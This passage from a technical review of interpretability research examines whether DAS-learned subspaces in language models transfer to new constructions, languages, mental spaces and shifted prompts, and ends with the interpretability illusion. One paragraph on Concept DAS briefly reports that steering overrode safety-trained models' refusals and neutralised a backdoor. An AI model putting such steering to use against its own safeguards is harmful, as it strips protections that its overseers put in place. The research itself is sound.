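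They also applied the directions to two control tasks that should not depend on a filler: choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the subject, and choosing "him" or a full stop depending on whether the verb takes an object.

### Log odds in place of IIA

The score is the log odds-ratio that Arora and colleagues had used for grammatical tasks. Write y_s for the next word that the source calls for and y_b for the one that the base calls for. With p for probabilities before the swap and p* for those after it,

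ODDS = log [ (p*(y_s) / p*(y_b)) ÷ (p(y_s) / p(y_b)) ].

For example, suppose the unedited model gives "him" a probability of 60% and the full stop 3%, so the odds of a full stop are 1 to 20. If the swap changes these probabilities to 10% and 30%, the odds become 3 to 1. They have grown by a factor of 60, and the natural logarithm of 60 is 4.1.

This swap would count as a success under IIA because it changes which answer is more likely. But a swap that raises the odds from 1:600 to 1:10 also scores 4.1, even though "him" is still much more likely. Log odds therefore capture partial effects that IIA misses, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the swap controls the answer. Log-odds scores also can't be compared directly with the IIA figures for Alpaca or *RAVEL*.

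Boguraev and colleagues averaged the score over 400 test sentences per construction and took the best layer at each position. For some comparisons they also divided by the score on the training constructions, so 1.00 means the direction works as well in the new construction as in the training ones.

### Which constructions share a direction

In single-clause sentences like those in the table, directions trained on the other constructions had a significantly larger effect on the one left out than on either control, at every position. The size of the loss depended on the position and on animacy, meaning whether the missing object is a person or a thing. Changing "I know who the man liked" to "I know what the man built" doesn't change the sentence's structure, so it shouldn't affect how well a direction for fillers and gaps works.

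The regression coefficients that Boguraev and colleagues published for Pythia-1.4B imply these average scores:

| Position of the swap | Trained constructions, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Trained constructions, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| Article ("the") | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
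| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

At the verb, switching to a new construction reduces the effect by only 6%, which was not statistically significant, while changing animacy reduces it by 39%. Boguraev and colleagues compare this with the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if the two sentences share words. The comparison may be apt, but changing animacy replaces "who" with "what" and, in most of the constructions, "him" with "it". So the direction probably encodes something about those particular words as well as the presence of a filler.

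Transfer was also uneven between constructions. A sample of 16,622 English sentences from the web contained 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 cases of topicalisation. Rare constructions, especially pseudo-clefts, tended to respond well to directions from other constructions. Embedded questions responded relatively weakly to such directions, but their own directions worked well on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions are frequent enough for the model to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that it processes rare ones with mechanisms borrowed from similar common ones.

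Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most common, but their directions didn't transfer broadly. Other constructions' directions had little effect on topicalisation, even though it is rare. The proposed explanation is that both differ grammatically from the others. Topicalisation is the only one of the seven with a full phrase such as "the boy" directly in the filler position, and relative clauses are the only ones that sit inside a noun phrase. Directions did transfer better between constructions that matched on such properties. But with only seven constructions, it is easy to find some property that accounts for two exceptions.

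A further experiment added a clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions trained on single-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", lost much of their effect at "said", and recovered gradually by "liked". The model reads from left to right, and nothing before "said" indicates that a second clause is coming, so the directions' success on the first few words doesn't show transfer to two-clause sentences. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer across clauses was not strong.

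### Fifteen languages

In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, a team that partly overlaps with the earlier one, extended the method beyond English in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They covered fifteen languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Bulgarian, Farsi, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Galician and Romanian. No phenomenon covers all fifteen, because languages differ in what their grammar marks. Chinese, for instance, doesn't mark grammatical number.

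| Phenomenon | English example | Next words | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Filler–gap | I know that / what she saw | the / . | 7 |

The seven languages in the filler–gap experiments were English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. The models were mGPT and tiny-aya-base, both built to be multilingual, and two Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All four handled the sentences well, with at least 90% accuracy on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and phenomenon.

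The researchers again trained single directions with DAS, but on one language at a time. They then applied each direction to 100 held-out minimal pairs in its own language and in every other available language. For all three phenomena, the effect in other languages was significantly larger than in two controls. In the first control, they applied the direction to a different phenomenon, such as using a number direction on pronoun gender. In the second, they kept the sentences but measured the odds between unrelated words such as "dog" and "give".

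#### Transfer follows grammatical similarity

Transfer within a language family exceeded general transfer only at some positions and in some models, and the difference was not significant for fillers and gaps. Syntactic distance, a finer measure, predicted the score better than language family did. The researchers represented each language by a list of its syntactic features and calculated the cosine distance between each pair of lists.

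Transfer was weaker at greater distances at all nine positions tested. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the log-odds score by 0.32 to 0.58 for the two kinds of agreement and by 0.54 to 1.04 for fillers and gaps. The largest drop, 1.04 on a natural-log scale, means the swap multiplies the odds by only about a third as much.

Grammatical distance is hard to separate from other kinds of similarity. It correlated strongly with how many tokens two languages share across ordinary text and how many cognates (related words) they share, and the study had too few languages to test each factor separately. Shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, because transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls.

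The frequency pattern from English did not clearly reappear. In mGPT, languages whose directions transferred well also tended to respond well to directions from other languages, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.89. These "hub" languages were the ones most similar to the others in the sample. The amount of training text correlated only weakly with being a hub for number agreement and for filler-gap dependencies, but the correlation was 0.72 for pronoun gender. The researchers call these figures suggestive because there were only 7 to 13 languages per phenomenon.

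They also consider a rival explanation, that the direction matches translated words instead of carrying a grammatical variable. This is plausible because their templates are close translations of one another. They argue that a translation direction wouldn't transfer better between grammatically similar languages, but it might, because such languages also share more words. Changing the answer words is a better test, and its results differ between the phenomena.

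### Beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests transfer between kinds of meaning. Its sentences give one object different colours in different mental spaces. A typical item describes a cup as blue in reality but green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. Other items replace the painting with a belief, a film, an earlier time or a hypothetical situation. Formal theories of meaning treat these cases differently, but the linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that they all involve one operation. The paper therefore tests whether a subspace trained on one kind of space also controls which colour the model gives in the others.

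#### The leakage baseline

The study first had to establish that the subspace did anything, because useless swaps also seemed to succeed. In one run on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of held-out items on which the model gave the painting's colour after the swap was:

| What the researchers swapped | Painting's colour given |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference between the average activations for the two spaces | 58.3% |
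| One direction learned by DAS | 88.3% |
| Two directions learned by DAS | 96.7% |
| Four directions learned by DAS | 100% |

The study calls the 58.3% a leakage baseline, arguing that a swap along any direction lets through some information about the painting's colour. This is high for a random direction, and part of it may come from items where the model would have given this colour anyway. Either way, only the margin above the baseline is evidence for the subspace. Under the earlier transfer-score formula, one learned direction scores (0.883 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583) = 0.72 rather than 0.88. Over three runs, random directions averaged 56%, the difference-of-averages method 59% and DAS 96%.

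#### Transfer between kinds of space

For the transfer test, the researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of space and applied it unchanged to the others. Random subspaces of the same size produced the target colour in only 28% to 38% of cases here, much closer to the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. The transfer index is the same kind of score as before, with random subspaces as the baseline and success on the training type, which was 100% in all three models, as the ceiling. If a subspace succeeds on 83% of items from other types and a random one on 37%, the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73.

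| Model | Average transfer index | Lowest and highest of three runs | Success on other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88 and 0.89 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 and 0.78 | 81% to 85% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 79% to 84% |

The researchers had decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or higher would count as one shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, but Qwen and Falcon3 each had at least one run below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. But a subspace trained on sentences about the past also controlled sentences about the future, with success rates of 81% to 90%, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces.

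#### Why transfer counts against overfitting

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* considers an objection based on the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. If a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm, DAS may only have found a direction that happens to produce the right colours on the training sentences. The paper replies partly that its map is a rotation and that every score is a margin over random subspaces. It also tests whether the direction transfers to other kinds of sentences, which training never rewarded. There is no reason to expect a direction that exploits some peculiarity of sentences about paintings to work on sentences about what Alice believes.

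This is a good argument against overfitting to one type of sentence, but a weaker one against overfitting to the whole dataset, because all the sentence types use the same four colours, the same kind of statement about reality and the same question position.

The shared subspace may also carry something more general than the identity of a particular space. In another experiment, the researchers compared what someone used to believe with what they believe now. At the position where the question selects a space, a subspace trained on the past belief had full control over past beliefs and none over present ones, and the reverse was also true. To reconcile this with the transfer results, the researchers suggest that different non-default spaces share a mechanism, while each is distinct from its own default. If so, the shared subspace carries something like "use the alternative value". It remains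 open whether the model separates two alternatives in the same way.

### Negated questions

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied subspaces learned on questions without negation to negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They used DAS to learn one subspace for the category of the answer (such as a city) and others for the preferred answer within each category. They then held the subspaces fixed and measured how adding a negation moved Gemma 3-12B's activations.

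Negating a question left the category subspace largely unchanged but shifted the preference subspaces. Within a category, the shift had a similar direction regardless of the original answer. Intervening along that direction favoured the answer the model gives most often to negated questions of that category. This is some evidence that the preference subspace keeps its intended meaning under negation.

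The finding about categories is less informative, since the analysis included only questions to which the model had given a suitable alternative. "Paris" and "Madrid" are both cities, so the model had to keep information about the category somewhere. Measuring how far activations move inside a subspace also doesn't show that a swap there would succeed on negated questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* measured the overlap between subspaces for cyclic concepts, which is similarly indirect evidence.

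### Could it be a shared output direction?

Near the end of a network, the activation at the last token has to contain the model's prediction for the next word. Suppose DAS, trained on embedded questions, finds a direction that doesn't represent a filler and only makes a full stop more likely than "him". That direction would still work on new questions and on any other task with the same two answers. A slightly more general direction, for "no object comes next", wouldn't represent a filler either, but it would work on all seven filler–gap constructions, including those that continue with "was" or a question mark.

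Telling these apart requires a task with the same answers but something else determining them. In the English study by Boguraev and colleagues, the control with two kinds of verb is such a task. "Yesterday that boy liked" should be followed by "him", while "Last night some man ran" should be followed by a full stop, because "ran" needs no object. Neither sentence contains a filler. An output direction should work as well here as on questions, but the learned directions had significantly less effect on this control than on any group of filler–gap sentences. This is the most direct evidence against both versions of the shared-output explanation.

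The control is informative only at the verb. At earlier positions, its paired sentences differ in words that don't affect the answer, such as "some" and "that", so it would show no effect even if the subspace were an output direction. The output-direction explanation is less plausible at those positions anyway, because a swap at "the" changes the answer several words later, which is hard to achieve with a direction that only affects the next word. An output direction could still contribute partly at the verb, since a significantly smaller effect need not be zero. The large loss there when "him" becomes "it" would be consistent with this.

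In the multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues, the control with "dog" and "give" is no help on this question. A direction that only promotes full stops wouldn't change the odds between those two words, so it would pass. (It differs from the control task of Arora and colleagues, who trained new directions on the arbitrary words.) The useful comparison is a test with new but grammatical answers, which the researchers could construct for two of the three phenomena:

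- **Number agreement.** "Has" and "have" replaced "is" and "are". The effect in other languages stayed consistently and significantly above both controls. The original answers also differ between languages, as with "is" and "are" in English and "è" and "sono" in Italian. A direction tied to particular answer words therefore can't explain this transfer.
- **Fillers and gaps.** A comma replaced the full stop in most languages, and the effect was mostly not significantly larger than for unrelated words. The exceptions were the verb position in three of the four models and the noun position in one.

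The researchers attribute the weaker filler–gap result to the small number of languages and to very high scores within each language, which make the normalised transfer scores look low. They may be right, but a full stop is the correct answer in five of the seven languages, so a shared answer token is a more plausible explanation for transfer here than for agreement. This study also has no control like the English one with two kinds of verb.

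For mental spaces, the subspace might likewise carry a colour rather than the choice of space. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests this by giving the source a different colour from either of the base's. For example, the base has a blue cup that is green in the painting, and the source is about a painting of a brown cup. The model should answer "brown" if the subspace carries the colour, and "green" if it carries the choice of space. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters switched to the base's painting colour, and gave the source's colour in at most 13% of cases. This rules out a simple colour direction for paintings. The study doesn't report the same control for transfers from one kind of space to another, so a colour direction could still account for some of their success.

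Another of the study's experiments gave the model a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time, but it never changed the model's inference about who received the object. The study concludes that the model reads the same colour through separate subspaces for reporting and for reasoning. But a direction close to the output would give the same result, and a test that only asked for the colour would have given the subspace a perfect score. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

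## Do causal subspaces predict and steer behaviour better when the inputs change?

In the transfer tests so far, researchers edit the model and check whether its answer changes as expected. If the model uses a subspace to produce its own answers, that subspace should also be informative without any edits. For example, if a subspace carries the comparison between a price and a lower bound, its contents on an unfamiliar prompt should help us predict whether the model will answer correctly. We have no such reason to expect this of a subspace that affects the output only when someone swaps its contents.

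*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's internal features predict its errors, using five tasks and ten changes to the prompts on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). Overall, features with a known causal role predicted errors better than other features did, especially after the prompts changed.

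### Predicting which answers are right

They call the problem correctness prediction. For a prompt x, the model M gives an answer M(x), and a label l is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The predictor has to estimate

P(l = 1 | M, x)

without seeing the label. It can learn from a "verified set" of labelled prompts of the original kind, but it gets no labels for the changed prompts.

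The measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Every test set contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a fall in the model's own accuracy doesn't automatically lower the AUC-ROC.

AUC-ROC and IIA can differ sharply. If swaps succeed on every new prompt, including those the model answers wrongly, IIA is perfect, but AUC-ROC is 0.5 because swap success does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A subspace can predict errors only if swaps fail mainly on the prompts the model gets wrong.

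### Counterfactual simulation

The first method assumes that a model that answers consistently well does so by some systematic procedure. An answer that it reaches in another way is then more likely to be wrong. Counterfactual simulation checks for the procedure one prompt at a time:

1. Use DAS to learn a subspace from 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the test prompt x and save the contents of the subspace.
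3. Swap those contents into k prompts from the verified set, all of which the model answers correctly.
4. For each of these, use the causal model to work out what the answer should become.
5. Take the share of swaps that give the expected answer as the score.

With b₁ to b_k as the verified prompts, and F_A(b, s) as before for the model's answer on base b after a swap from source s, the score is

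f(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[ F_A(b_i, x) = expected answer for b_i ].

Suppose a model must find the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, and the causal variable is whether that name came first or second. The test sentence mentions Li Bai and then Du Fu, and the model answers "Du Fu", the second name. A verified sentence mentions Anna and then Ben, and the model normally answers "Anna". If the test run's subspace holds "second", swapping it into the verified run should change the answer to "Ben". If that happens with 19 of 20 verified sentences, the answer "Du Fu" scores 0.95. If the model mostly still answers "Anna", "Du Fu" gets a low score and probably didn't come from the position variable.

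Using many verified prompts averages out the influence of everything outside the subspace. A variant of the method compares the probabilities of the first few output tokens, which avoids extracting an answer from the text.

For the name task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to come from either the test prompt or the model's own answer. Using the prompt tests whether the model's internal variable has the right value, and requires a rule for solving the task. If the expected value comes from the model's answer, the method tests whether that answer agrees with the variable, so it would miss cases where the model computes the wrong position and then reports it. Near-perfect scores on this task would be more impressive if the expected value came from the model's answer.

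### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation is expensive because each test prompt needs k extra runs. Value probing replaces those runs with a linear classifier. The classifier learns from the verified set to recognise the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the contents of the subspace. On a test prompt, the score is the probability that it gives to the most likely value:

f(x) = max over v of P(v | contents of the subspace on x).

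The model's answer gets a high score if the classifier is 98% sure of "second", and a low score if the classifier is split 55 to 45. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, which learns directly from examples of right and wrong answers, value probing and counterfactual simulation need no wrong examples. This is an advantage when errors are rare.

Huang and colleagues expect low confidence both when an activation falls between two values and when it falls outside the region that the training examples occupy. The second expectation doesn't always hold, because a linear classifier with two classes becomes more confident as an activation moves further from the boundary, even far beyond the training examples. This may be one reason value probing was less reliable.

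### The tasks and the changes

| Task | Causal variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two bounds? | The two comparisons | Another currency symbol; typos |
| Which name isn't repeated? | Its position | Names of Chinese poets; the sentence retold as a story with a question |
| Which country is a city in? | The country | A Japanese template; example cities that are all in one country |
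| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | The position of the answer | Labels "Alfa, Bravo, Charlie, Delta" for A to D; a false option stating that A is correct |
| Pretend not to know *Harry Potter* | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

The price, name and city questions come from the earlier work on Alpaca, indirect object identification and *RAVEL*. In the *Harry Potter* task, the model is instructed to act as if it didn't know the books, and a user then asks which book a passage comes from. Withholding the answer counts as correct.

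Huang and colleagues chose input changes that leave the task the same but make the model less accurate. Accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points. The largest drop, from 98% to 71%, came from retelling the name task as a story.

They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. The first is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output tokens, with and without a temperature adjustment that flattens the probabilities. The second is a correctness probe on activations chosen without regard to their causal role, either at the last token of the prompt or at places that hold background information. They also trained correctness probes at the location of the causal variable.

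### Results on the original prompts

The table gives AUC-ROC, with the best of four versions of the confidence score for each task.

| Task | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal location | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Cities | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
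| Exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| *Harry Potter* | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |

These results give little reason to prefer causal features. Counterfactual simulation is clearly ahead only on names. On exam questions it does slightly worse than the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of subjects. Law and abstract algebra questions share a multiple-choice format but differ in content, so a variable for the position of the answer covers only a small part of what the model has to do.

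### Results on the changed prompts

The differences are larger once the prompts change. These are the scores for seven of the ten changes:

| Change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal location | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
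| Cities: Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: false option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| *Harry Potter*: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| *Harry Potter*: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues reported an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier baselines. The last-token probe tied for the highest score on the original price questions, 0.955, but fell to 0.627 when only the currency symbol changed. Counterfactual simulation fell less, from 0.907 to 0.856.

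Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence was small for the Japanese template, the false option and the reworded *Harry Potter* request. On the reworded request, the gap of 0.033 was smaller than the standard deviation of counterfactual simulation's score, 0.056. Confidence was clearly better on longer *Harry Potter* passages, but that result comes from one version of the confidence score, which rose from 0.664 on the original prompts to 0.931 on the longer passages and fell to 0.491 on the reworded request. A user would have had trouble knowing in advance when to trust that score. When the exam labels changed from letters to words, both probes scored 0.784, value probing scored 0.777 and the best confidence score was 0.761, so the choice of feature again made little difference.

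The results for cities also show that the advantage of counterfactual simulation depends on the size of the change. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with example cities from seven countries. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score (0.933) was as good as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation was still at 0.931.

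### Is it the feature or the method?

Counterfactual simulation uses a different feature from the baselines, but it also tests each prompt many times against different backgrounds, which might improve prediction by itself. The correctness probes allow a fairer comparison because they use the same method and change only the location.

That comparison is informative only for the price, name and city tasks. For exam questions and *Harry Potter*, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, so the "causal" and "non-causal" probes are practically the same. Across the six changes to the other three tasks, probes at the causal location averaged 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the last token and 0.68 for background information. But when the name task became a story, the background probe scored 0.749 and the causal one 0.665.

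The identical scores for exam questions suggest that these probes read the whole activation at a location, not just the DAS subspace. If so, the scores support the choice of layer and token but can't show whether DAS found the right directions there.

Comparing IIA with AUC-ROC across layers and subspace sizes gives better evidence about the subspaces. On the original prompts, subspaces with higher IIA tended to predict correctness better, until IIA approached 1 and further gains stopped helping. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They propose using AUC-ROC to choose between subspaces with similar IIA.

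I think predicting errors is a sensible tie-breaker but a poor test of whether a variable is genuine. A model could compute a variable correctly and use it on every prompt, and make all its mistakes in a later step, in which case the variable would be genuine but useless for predicting errors.

### What better prediction can support

These results support the claim that causal subspaces track the model's mechanism, since a task-specific fit would be less likely to keep predicting errors after the prompts change. Huang and colleagues also found that many features predicted correctness on the original prompts, but the few that still predicted it on changed prompts were the ones with causal effects.

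The comparison is between groups of features, though, and a group can do better on average even if some of its members are spurious. The causal models came from earlier research that had already tested them, and the team chose the best layers partly by how well they predicted correctness on validation prompts of the original kind. None of the baselines was a DAS subspace trained for a wrong causal model, so we don't know how often a bad subspace would have predicted errors just as well. The tests on changed prompts also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Counterfactual simulation beat confidence on the city task in two other Llama models too, but those tests used only the original kind of prompt.

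A feature can predict errors without being part of the mechanism. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as balanced or not, using training data that left the exact rule ambiguous. Observational tools applied to the models' attention patterns could predict their behaviour outside the training distribution without causal interventions. Although the task was a toy one, the result undermines any argument that infers causal use from successful prediction alone.

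Question difficulty is another possible explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can predict correctness across questions by recognising the hard ones. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to such predictions once the baseline included difficulty, although they still helped separate two answers to the same question. This concern applies most directly to Huang and colleagues' correctness probes, which were trained on right and wrong answers to different questions. Counterfactual simulation never trains on wrong answers, so it can't learn to recognise hard questions in the same way.

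### Steering with Concept DAS

Steering vectors use a learned direction to change a model's behaviour, but in earlier work cited by *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they often generalised poorly to unfamiliar or even slightly reworded prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied a lot between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the training examples' activation differences pointed in similar directions, which suggests that a vector is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour.

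*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* attributes part of the problem to training. Many steering methods use strong objectives from fine-tuning, which makes them prone to overfitting and sometimes produces unnatural text. The paper hypothesizes that good steering depends on finding the model's own mechanism rather than forcing a preferred output. Its method, Concept DAS, keeps the subspace swap from DAS but changes the training target.

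Ordinary DAS raises the probability of one predicted answer as far as it can. Concept DAS instead trains the edited model's whole output distribution to match a counterfactual one. If the target distribution gives a word a probability of 70%, for example, training moves the word towards 70% rather than 99%. Swaps also work in both directions, so the same intervention can add or remove a concept. The strength of the edit comes from real activations, which reduces the need for tuning.

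The main comparison used AxBench, a large benchmark for steering methods. Concept DAS didn't always beat methods that optimise for preferred outputs, though it may benefit more from larger models. In two case studies, it overrode safety-trained models' refusals and neutralised a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) in a model's chain of thought, while preserving the models' general usefulness. The paper describes Concept DAS as a complement to preference optimisation that is robust only under certain conditions.

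These main results concern control and side effects, and don't compare steering on familiar inputs with steering on shifted ones. The mixed result on AxBench also gives only limited support to the hypothesis about mechanisms, because methods that only push for preferred outputs sometimes steered as well or better. One could test that hypothesis under shift by training both kinds of intervention on the same prompts, freezing them, and measuring how much of each one's effect remains on reworded prompts.

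## Can a spurious subspace pass the test?

A spurious subspace can pass a transfer test, because a swap can control a model's answer by joining two directions that the model never connects in normal operation. The swap will also work in any other context where both directions keep their roles. A small example with two coordinates shows this.

### Two unrelated directions

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is negative when the subject of the sentence is a man and positive when it is a woman. The sign of the second coordinate determines the verb the model produces next, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones. "The man near the counter" and "The woman near the counter" are both singular, so both have a second coordinate of −0.5.

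We use the sentence about the man, (−2, −0.5), as the base and the sentence about the woman, (2, −0.5), as the source, then swap along the direction a = (1, 1)/√2.

- The source minus the base is (4, 0).
- Its component along a is 4/√2 = 2.83.
- The edit therefore adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2).
- The new activation is (0, 1.5).

The second coordinate is now positive, so the answer changes from "is" to "are". We would expect this from a model that chose the verb by the subject's gender, but this model doesn't, since it answers "is" for both sentences without the edit. Pairs of the same gender don't expose the problem either. Their difference is zero, so the swap changes nothing, as the false hypothesis predicts. So IIA would be 100%.

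A new template might move every activation by a constant, or bring the two genders closer together:

| Change | Base | Source | After the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (0, 1.5) | are |
| +5 along the first axis | (3, −0.5) | (7, −0.5) | (5, 1.5) | are |
| −3 along the second axis | (−2, −3.5) | (2, −3.5) | (0, −1.5) | is |
| Genders closer together | (−0.4, −0.5) | (0.4, −0.5) | (0, −0.1) | is |

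The swap raises the second coordinate by half the gap between the genders. The answer flips if this is more than the steering margin, the distance from the base to the boundary between "is" and "are". A shift along the first axis changes neither the gap nor the margin. A shift of −3 along the second axis raises the margin from 0.5 to 3.5, so the swap is too small to flip the answer. A spurious subspace therefore transfers whenever the gap and the margin persist, even though the model never links gender to verbs.

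The cross-context design is stricter here too. If the source, (2, −0.5), comes from the old template and the base, (3, −0.5), comes from the template shifted by +5, the swap gives (2.5, −1) and the verb stays "is". But a genuine variable whose coordinates had shifted could also fail this way, so we couldn't tell from this failure which kind of subspace we had.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found something similar in a real language model and called it an interpretability illusion. It combines a causally disconnected direction, which separates the inputs but does not affect later computation, with a dormant direction, which could change the output but has about the same value on all the inputs. Swapping values along a combined direction at an angle α from the disconnected one changes the dormant component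 by the class gap times cos α sin α. This change reaches its maximum, half the gap, at 45 degrees.

They illustrate it with a network that takes one number x, stores it in three neurons as (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, so the output is always x. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron instead also gives 5. The two swaps give the same output for every pair of numbers, so no test on new inputs could distinguish them.

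#### A direction in GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately and adds its output to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream for each token. So at least 2,304 independent directions in the space of hidden activations have no effect on the rest of the model.

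Makelov and colleagues used the Mary and John task, where the variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that in GPT-2, heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position into the residual stream, heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, and the layer 8 MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it.

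Their main score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the logit difference, the log odds of the right name against the repeated one. The difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely, which is the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
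| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, although the rest of the network doesn't use that part. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes any information along the direction, made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The same contrast appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, so the illusion isn't limited to single directions.

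Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a variable to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP takes its input from the residual stream, so its neurons will reflect the variable whether or not the MLP uses it. Some other direction in the MLP will write to the part of the residual stream that later heads read. When the researchers trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The illusion therefore depends more on the MLP's position than on what it has learned.

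#### Did the illusory direction transfer?

The spurious subspace passed the test, at least on the logit measure. All the scores in the table, including the 46.7% reduction, already measure transfer, because the names, places, objects and template in the test sentences were absent from training. Training used two templates, including one about a long argument, and testing used the third, about two people working somewhere.

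The spurious direction probably transfers because GPT-2 computes the position of the repeated name in much the same way for new names and templates. The MLP activations reflect this position in every case, so the spurious direction works wherever the genuine one does. A researcher who saw the transfer could rightly conclude that GPT-2 has a general variable for name position, but would be wrong to conclude that this MLP helps compute or use it.

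Testing on broader data did reveal ordinary overfitting. When the researchers trained DAS on one template with only two names, the effect was significantly larger on the training data than on a test set with all the names and templates. The illusory direction has a different problem, which this kind of test doesn't detect.

This is only one example of a spurious subspace passing, and it is weak by the usual standard. The three templates are similar, each opening with "Then" and two names, and an IIA of 4.2% means the swap hardly ever changed the answer. Someone who looked only at IIA would have rejected the direction before testing transfer.

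### The reply by the developers of DAS

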